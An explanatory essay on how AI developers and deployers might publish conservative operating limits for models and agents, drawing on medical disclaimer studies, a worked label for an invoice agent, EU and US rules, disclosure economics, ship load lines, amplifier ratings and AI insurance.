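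Medical disclaimers in chatbot answers became much rarer between 2022 and 2025. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released in those years on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Models that read images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. Across all years, answers to questions about medication safety and interactions had the lowest disclaimer rate, 2.5%, although a wrong answer about a dose can do serious harm.

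These figures depend heavily on what counts as a disclaimer. The researchers counted only statements that the model was not a doctor or could not give medical advice, and left out suggestions to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted those suggestions. Of the 908 answers they collected from four models in July 2025, 97% advised the patient to consult a professional. The advice was more urgent when the symptoms were more urgent.

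Disclaimer rates in newer models do not fit a simple decline either. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about back pain, 82.8% of text answers had a disclaimer, including every answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Only 28% of answers to questions with images had one, and none from those two models did, though each model was asked only five such questions. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found them in very few of its answers about chest X-rays by late 2024. A different prompt or user interface might explain much of that gap.

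The loss of "I am not a doctor" probably matters less than it would appear from the numbers, because general disclaimers do little. A referral is more valuable because it tells the user what to do, and even more so when it varies with the danger. Disclaimers often don't vary this way. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case had a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, so a patient could not have used the disclaimer to tell a risky answer from a safe one.

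### Labels for clinicians

Hospitals have tried something closer to a drug label. In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published "Model Facts", a one-page label for a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label covers what the model predicts, how it performed at each test site, how to use it and when not to. It warns against using the model in intensive care without further tests, because nobody had evaluated it there. Most system cards don't include a limit on use together with the reason for it.

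In 2024, the Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and technology companies, released a draft model card that developers fill in for hospitals considering their products. It has fields for the intended users and patients, out-of-scope settings, and known risks. A hospital can compare the completed cards for two products.

There is little public evidence that clinicians or buyers read such labels. Sendak and colleagues described how they designed theirs but did not report whether it changed anyone's decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, participants opened the AI's linked sources for about a third of the questions but reported using them for about two-thirds. This suggests that many users will never see a label that is only available behind a link, and that a survey asking whether they read it will overstate the number who did.

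### Four readers of one envelope

The people and programs that use an envelope make different decisions, so one document will not suit them all.

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Which product to choose | Tested and rated limits, in the same units for every product |
| Administrator | Which permissions to set | Each limit, the setting that enforces it, and the changes that end the rating |
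| Worker | Whether to give the agent this job | One limit and one action, where the job starts |
| Another software agent | Whether to send a request | Exact values, units, a fallback, a version and an expiry date |

A little good information helps buyers, but adding more may help little. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people choose from a pool of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the poor ones, though less so when most of the pool was poor. Another group also saw a score for the quality of each system's data. They avoided poor systems too but remained reluctant to delegate, handing over only about 58% of decisions even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about a fifth less than they could have by delegating everything.

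Comparison also requires a common format, which model cards lack. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, used a language model to rearrange 48 cards into one template, and typically lost only 4.5% of the information. But only just over half of the new cards they generated from a model's files were entirely correct, and sections such as "Caveats and Recommendations" resembled the human versions less closely than factual sections did. A buyer would look for limits in sections like "Caveats and Recommendations", so a person should write them from test results.

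Administrators need documents about the deployed application, since the same model can be used with many prompts and tools. Caut, Zenebe and colleagues (2026) propose a "prompt card" for this purpose in *What You Prompt Is What You Get*. Their example is a program that writes summaries of football players. Its card excludes questions unrelated to the data. It also excludes professional scouting, because the data are from the 2017–18 season and the program's capabilities are limited. An administrator who later adds current data can see that the limited capabilities are still a reason not to use the program for scouting.

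A software agent needs limits stated in exact terms rather than in phrases such as "long statements". A supplier's agent that sends statements to the invoice agent needs a field such as `max_lines: 50`, a definition of a line that specifies whether subtotals count, and a second field such as `if_exceeded: send_to_clerk`. Existing standards cover part of this. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, an agent publishes a file that lists its skills and the formats it accepts. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Under its specification, programs should not trust these marks unless they trust the server that supplied them. Neither standard originally had a field for a tested limit or a rating's expiry date, though developers can add their own. The invoice company should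 also check every incoming request itself, because the sender's agent may ignore the published limits.

### Should users see the margin?

If the clerk knows that the agent passed its tests on 100-line statements, she may treat 100 lines, not 50, as the real limit. A messy 100-line statement would then have no margin. If she miscounted and submitted 120 lines, she would be beyond what the company had shown to be acceptable.

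People do use up safety that they know they have. When part of a Munich taxi fleet got anti-lock brakes in the 1980s, those cabs had about as many accidents as the rest, and observers found that their drivers took more risks. The comparison is loose, because better brakes are not the same as a hidden reserve. A cockpit dial does not show the reserve. If the 90% rule for small aeroplanes applied to the Cessna, its designers must have allowed for at least 181 knots, but the highest marking on the dial is 163.

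Keeping the tested limit and the reason for the margin secret also causes problems. A clerk who gets an 80-line statement past the 50-line limit and finds the result correct may conclude that the company made the limit up, and then doubt the limit on bank details as well. A buyer who sees only "50 lines" can't tell whether the product is weak or the limit is cautious. People also can't argue for a smaller margin unless they know what it is for, as with the nuclear operators' 2% margin.

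These arguments concern different readers, so the company can largely satisfy both. Buyers and administrators should get the tested limit, the rated limit, the test counts and the reason for the gap. The clerk's screen should show the rated limit and what to do when a job exceeds it. If she looks up the tested limit, she should find beside it a note that it was measured on old, tidy statements. Like the yellow arc, checked exceptions such as the one for long contracts give experienced clerks a legitimate way to use some of the margin.

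### A label for the invoice agent

This label is for the clerk. The limits come from the company's test results, while the weak spot, version numbers and dates are invented for illustration.

| Subject | Limit | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank details | The agent must never change them | Call the supplier on the number in the ledger, then make the change yourself |
| Payments | The agent prepares, you approve | Compare the account number with the ledger; after 50 approvals in a day, pass the rest on |
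| Sources | The ledger and known suppliers' emails | If the agent mentions a website, stop the job and call IT |
| Statements | Up to 50 lines | Reconcile longer ones yourself; do not split them |
| Contracts | Up to 40 pages | From 41 to 60 pages, check the answer against the contract and record the result; above 60, do the job yourself |
| Supplier queries | Payment dates only, up to 3 invoices | Answer all others yourself |
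| Known weak spot | Credit notes on statements | Check each one against the ledger |
| Interrupted jobs | Do not restart at once | Open the list of unfinished items, because some payments may already have gone out |
| Version | Model 4.1, set-up 12, tested November 2026 | If the screen shows another version, stop and call IT |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027, or any change to the model, prompt or tools | Stop using the agent until a new label appears |

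The list puts the most dangerous task first, as on a drug label, and has no line stating that the agent can make mistakes. The clerk should rarely have to read all ten lines, because the software can show the line on contracts when she opens a contract. Users are also less likely to start ignoring a limit that appears only when it applies.

Before relying on the label, the company should test it the way it tested approvals, by sending clerks fake requests to change bank details and counting how many clerks phone the supplier. If many don't, bolder type is unlikely to help much. The company could instead put the supplier's phone number on the form and have the software block the change until a second clerk has confirmed the call.

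## Do law and competition favour publishing conservative limits?

The invoice company pays for its own agent's mistakes, so it gains by giving its clerks accurate limits. When a firm sells agents to others, its customers bear most of the cost of a mistake, and the firm may lose a sale if a rival advertises a higher limit. Competition therefore tends to push published limits up towards the tested ones. European and American laws make some of these firms disclose what their systems are for and where they fail, but the main laws do not require a margin between published and tested limits.

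### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring published operating limits, though only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The "provider", usually the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, must supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the system's intended purpose, its tested and expected accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and the risks of foreseeable misuse.

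A firm that sells CV-screening software could comply by stating that its software agreed with expert recruiters on 94% of CVs, but on only 88% of those longer than ten pages. Employers would then know that the software does worse on long CVs, which is more than they can learn from most system cards. The firm would not have to recommend a maximum length, let alone one below ten pages.

The duty to state the accuracy that users can expect can be a reason to include a margin. If the software usually does worse in real offices than in tests, a provider who copies the test score into the instructions has arguably misstated the expected accuracy. The provider should lower the figure before publishing it, as the EPA did with fuel economy.

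The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a number, and the technical standards meant to supply the detail are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the rest. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law, so a standard that included a margin would strongly influence providers.

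According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that it presents a serious risk even when used as instructed. An employer who ran 15-page CVs through software rated for ten pages would therefore be breaking the law. That gives the published limit some force, but it also gives the provider a selfish reason to set it low, since responsibility for anything above the limit shifts to the employer.

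### When a deployer becomes the provider

The invoice agent is not high-risk, because paying suppliers is not among the high-risk uses listed in the Act. It would become high-risk if the company also had it score how carefully each clerk checks payments and used the scores in performance reviews, because evaluating workers is a listed use. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including testing and documentation.

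The original provider has to help the new one, and under the 2026 amendments this includes informing it about "known limitations and failure modes". The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A seller can therefore avoid handing over its evidence about failures by writing one sentence of exclusion. Publishing detailed operating limits without that sentence does not remove the duty.

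The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make such exclusions harder to abuse. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently limit its use, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes it. The Commission wants limitations "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials", and a good envelope would describe them that way.

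These guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected the final version by the end of 2026. They will be hardest to apply to general-purpose products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that users choose what such a system is for, and may take on a provider's duties if they choose a high-risk use.

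None of the high-risk rules applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation published in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The rules for listed uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

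### American disclosure rules

California's SB 53 covers developers of the largest models. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and that it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a transparency report. The report must include the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on them.

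A developer could probably satisfy this with a line about coding, writing and research, and a link to its usage policy. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that its aim is more transparency, and that safety will also depend on developers taking due care.

American regulators check a medical device's stated limits against evidence. The manufacturer has to state the device's "indications for use", meaning the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina.

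Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, led a trial of the system's ability to detect diabetic retinopathy in 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. To succeed, the system had to detect more than 85% of cases and correctly clear more than 82.5% of people without the disease. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The FDA authorised it for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, using one model of camera, and advised against using it in pregnancy. These limits closely follow the conditions of the trial, so the FDA required evidence for the full range of approved use but did not require that range to be narrower than the conditions tested. Doctors may still use the system outside its approved uses, as they do with drugs.

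American hospitals are about to lose a rule that requires something similar for software outside the FDA's authority. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists nine categories of these facts, including "cautioned out-of-scope use", where a developer would describe the patients and situations for which it advises against using the tool.

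On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, finalised a rule that removes all 31, effective 28 December. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents this as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the office also cut 14 of its 60 certification criteria. ONC had proposed cutting 34, so it dropped many of its planned cuts but kept this one. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports an estimated saving of $1.55 billion from the whole rule.

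According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the office justified the proposed removal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already address the safety of algorithms. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital teams that choose and monitor software. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the information to a nutrition label.

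Both sides may be right, because they have different readers of the label in mind. A doctor on a night shift has no time for 31 facts, but a purchasing committee does, and it needs them before the doctor sees the alert. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital chain will find that easier than a small rural hospital, because a supplier would lose more business by refusing the chain.

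### Liability for foreseeable misuse

A new EU directive on product liability counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

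A court deciding whether a product is defective will consider its instructions and how the maker could reasonably have expected people to use it, which can include some misuse. The directive's preamble adds that warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. Suppose a company sells an app that reads medicine packets and calculates doses, and its instructions limit it to adult patients. A parent uses it for a child and gives too much. The company could easily have foreseen this, so the instructions might not protect it. It would have been safer to make the app ask for the patient's age and refuse to answer for children.

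This gives companies a reason to leave a margin, although the directive doesn't require one. When some users will foreseeably exceed a limit slightly, the maker is better off if the product still works just beyond it. A clear limit also helps the maker in court, because a judge can reduce the compensation when the injured person was partly at fault.

The directive would be little help to the invoice company, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover money paid to a fraudster. The company's rights against the seller of its agent would depend mainly on their contract.

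| Rule | What the seller has to state | Does it require a margin? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Purpose, tested and expected accuracy, known risks | No |
| California's SB 53 | Intended uses and general restrictions | No |
| US medical devices | Condition and patients, supported by evidence | No, limits can match the test conditions |
| US health-record software | 31 facts per predictive tool, until 28 December 2026 | No |
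| EU product liability | Nothing specific, but courts consider the instructions | No, but foreseeable misuse is a reason to have one |

Six national cyber security agencies advise starting agents on low-risk tasks. That goes further than any of these rules, but nobody has to follow the advice.

### Would good sellers disclose anyway?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that sellers will disclose their quality even when no law requires it, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five firms sell agents that reconcile statements, and their tested limits are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 lines. If none of them publishes its limit, buyers will assume the average, 60. The firms at 80 and 100 lose by being underestimated, so they publish. Buyers now know that the remaining three average 40, so the firm at 60 publishes too. The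 last two average 30, so the firm at 40 publishes, and buyers can work out that the one firm that hasn't published is the worst.

Competition pushes sellers to disclose their quality only if they know it, can prove it cheaply and measure it in the same way, and if buyers assume the worst of a seller that publishes nothing. Real markets often don't meet these conditions. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings in American supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. All the low-fat dressings already had labels, but most of the fattier ones did not, and the fattiest lost sales once they had to add one. Some buyers had evidently not guessed what a missing label meant. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) likewise found that people were not suspicious enough when others withheld information.

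The market for agents has not unravelled either, since most products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had no published safety evaluation of their own. Several of the assumptions behind unravelling fail here. A seller often does not know its agent's limit, because that depends on each customer's invoices, suppliers and permissions. Proving a limit takes a lot of testing, as the invoice company's 2,800 test statements show, and different testers get different scores for the same model. A buyer also can't tell whether a seller that publishes nothing had bad results or never ran the test.

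Competition may not produce margins even if unravelling works perfectly, because unravelling leads firms to disclose their tested limits rather than their rated ones. If the firm whose agent passed at 100 lines published a cautious 50, buyers would rank it below the firm that passed at 60 and advertised 60. Each firm therefore does best by publishing the highest number it can defend. A cautious firm can avoid the lower ranking by publishing both numbers, provided that buyers look at both and believe the larger one.

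### Ship load lines

British shipowners had a similar incentive in the 19th century. A ship that carries more cargo earns more on each voyage, but it floats lower and is more likely to sink in bad weather. Samuel Plimsoll, a member of Parliament, campaigned for a mark on the hull that would show when a ship was fully loaded. In 1876 Parliament required owners to paint one, a circle with a horizontal line through it, and made it an offence to load a ship until the line was under water. But Parliament let the owners decide where to put the mark, so they could paint it too high to limit the load.

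Shipowners who marked a cautious load line lost cargo to less cautious rivals, and the law then held them to the line they had marked, while owners who marked a high line lost nothing. SB 53 has a weaker form of the same flaw. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million for not following their own published safety frameworks, but they decide most of what the frameworks contain, so they can make compliance easier by promising less.

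In 1882 Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships for insurers and merchants, published tables for calculating how much of a ship's hull should stay above water, given its size and type. Parliament, which had made owners paint a load line on their ships in 1876, made official tables compulsory in 1890. Owners then complained that foreign competitors could still load as they pleased, and in 1906 Parliament extended the rules to foreign ships using British ports. The government also relaxed the tables that year so that many ships could load more deeply, and critics later said this cost lives.

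A modern ship has several load lines, because the safe load depends on the sea and the season. Under the international rules, the winter line is lower than the summer line by 1/48 of the depth at which the ship may sit in the water in summer. A ship that may sit 9.6 metres deep in summer must float 20 centimetres higher in winter. Sailors, shipowners and inspectors can all see the lines, and nobody has to trust the owner's judgement about where they should be.

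Regulators could calculate a load line from a ship's shape because ships of similar shape float in similar ways. They have no comparable way to calculate limits for AI agents. Two agents built on the same model may have very different limits, so a regulator who wanted to set limits directly would not know what they should be.

### Amplifier power ratings

American regulators standardised how the power of home audio amplifiers was measured and left the rating to the seller. In the early 1970s, makers advertised power in whatever way produced the biggest number. An amplifier that could deliver 50 watts continuously to each of two speakers reached 100 watts per speaker at the peak of each sound wave, so an advertiser could add the two peaks and call it a 200-watt amplifier. A maker who honestly advertised a 60-watt amplifier would appear to be selling a much weaker one.

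The Federal Trade Commission's rule, which took effect in November 1974, required makers that advertised power to state the continuous power per channel, with both channels of a stereo amplifier running. They also had to state the electrical load, the range of frequencies and the maximum distortion, but they could still choose those conditions. A receiver produces more watts when tested with a single tone and a lot of distortion than when tested across the whole range of hearing, and many buyers did not read the small print. The Commission did not require the same load, frequency range and distortion limit for everyone until August 2024.

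Harsh test conditions also add costs. Before measuring, testers had to run the amplifier for an hour at a third of its rated power, which heats many amplifiers more than full power does. Makers objected that this forced them to add expensive cooling not needed for playing music, and in 2000 the Commission reduced the level to an eighth of rated power.

The amplifier rule made a margin easier to sell, though it did not require one. NAD's 3020 amplifier, introduced in 1978, was rated at only 20 watts per channel. Reviewers measured considerably more, and it became one of the best-known amplifiers of its time. The low rating helped NAD because independent testers could find and report the extra power. A cautious seller of AI agents would need agreed test conditions and independent testers to benefit in the same way. A standard test for reconciling statements might specify how many lines the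 statements have, how untidy they are, and what counts as a mistake.

### Useful work forgone

The most direct drawback of a conservative limit is that people have to do more work without the system. Suppose the invoice company receives eight statements a month with between 51 and 100 lines, and each takes a clerk an hour. The rated limit of 50 lines then adds 96 hours to the clerk's work each year. In the tests, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate at 100 lines was 0.9%, so it would make at most about one mistake a year on those 96 statements. The limit is worthwhile only if that mistake would be worse for the company than about 110 hours of extra work.

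If real statements were messy enough to make the agent fail ten times as often as it did on the test statements, it would make about nine mistakes a year, and the limit would be worthwhile if each did more harm than losing 11 hours of work. That still seems like a lot for a routine reconciliation, but a mistake in an action such as a large payment could easily do more harm than that.

A tiered rating reduces the extra work caused by a conservative limit. The company could let the agent handle statements of up to 50 lines alone, and those of 51 to 100 lines if a clerk checks the result. If a check takes 15 minutes, the clerk spends 24 hours a year on the second tier instead of 96. Ships' seasonal load lines work in a similar way, as do the two strength values that aircraft designers use for the same metal. More tiers make the label harder to read, though, and if the clerk checks carelessly,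 the agent is in effect handling the longer statements alone.

### Users who go elsewhere

A deployer also can't assume that people will do work outside the limits by hand, because they may use a worse tool instead. A clerk who may not give the company's agent an 80-line statement can paste it into a chatbot on her own phone. Nobody has tested that chatbot for this job, and it may store the supplier's data. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which both sell AI products, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. The survey did not establish that strict limits were the reason.

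The company can reduce this risk by offering an approved route for jobs above the limit, such as the checked tier, and by asking clerks which limits hinder their work. It can do less about customers who switch to a supplier that publishes higher limits. Britain dealt with the equivalent problem for ships by applying its rules to foreign competitors in its ports. Common test conditions would be a milder remedy, because a buyer could see that the other supplier had the same tested limit and had published it without a margin.

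### Limits that shift the blame

A seller can also use a limit to protect itself instead of its customers. "Not for use where accuracy matters" is a very conservative limit on an accounting agent, but no accountant who uses the agent could obey it. The seller expects customers to ignore the limit, so it loses no business by publishing it and can use it as an excuse when something goes wrong.

Courts may not accept a published warning as an excuse. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the correct policy was on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another. The decision concerned a small claim and does not bind other courts, but it is consistent with the EU directive's preamble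 and the Commission's draft guidelines, which both limit how far a warning can protect a seller.

Buyers can check for themselves whether a limit is genuine. If it is, the seller provides the test behind it, tells users what to do when they reach it, and keeps its own advertising within it. A seller that forbids use in finance but shows an accounts department in its advertisement fails the advertising check.

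### A low rating mistaken for low capability

Officials who assess whether a model is dangerous might mistake its rated limits for the limits of what it can do. If a developer rated an agent for tasks of up to one hour, officials could conclude that it cannot carry out a week-long cyberattack. The agent might complete week-long tasks fairly often, just not often enough for a customer to depend on it. A developer could also deliberately publish low limits to avoid regulation.

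A cautious user should take a lower figure from the same test results than a cautious official. Suppose a model succeeds at 12 of 20 difficult computer security tasks. With 95% confidence, its true success rate is at least 39%, and with the same confidence it is at most 78%. A company that wants to rely on the model to defend its network should plan on 39%. An official who wants to know how much the model could help an attacker should assume 78%, and should also ask whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance.

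Developers can avoid the confusion by publishing a separate capability report and stating in the envelope that it does not describe the system's full capability. California already partly separates the two kinds of disclosure. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every frontier developer has to list intended uses, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. An official should rely on those assessments, and ask to see the tests, whatever the rated limit is.

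### What insurers and certifiers ask for

Insurers have a financial reason to care about margins, because they pay when a system falls short, but many have avoided the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. A company that relies on its ordinary policy may therefore have no cover for harm its agent causes.

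Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI performance. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered insurance for sellers that guarantee their customers a level of accuracy. Its specialists first examine the system's test results, and the policy pays out if the system performs worse than guaranteed. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a similar policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%.

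The premium for such a policy would depend on the margin. Suppose an agent matches 95% of invoices correctly and its seller guarantees 94%, measured over 1,000 invoices. The agent will fall below the guarantee by chance about 7% of the time. If the seller guarantees 92%, this will almost never happen, and the insurer can charge much less. The agent could still become worse, but the lower guarantee leaves more room for that too. A seller could then weigh the saving on the premium against the sales it might lose by promising less, which is a better way to choose a margin than habit.

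Certification schemes focus more on tests and controls than on limits. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. It requires independent technical testing at least every three months and safeguards against agents using their tools in unauthorised ways, but it does not prescribe a margin between tested and published limits. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a company can be certified without having tested how many lines its agent can handle.

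The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for agents that meet the standard, so it gains when buyers think they need certification. Armilla also sells both assessments and insurance. A firm that only sells certificates can profit from being lenient, but a firm that also bears the losses will eventually lose money by it. A broker that passes the risk to an insurer bears less of it. Before relying on a certificate, the invoice company should ask which version of the agent the testers used, how many tests they ran and how many failed, and whether the tools and permissions matched its own.
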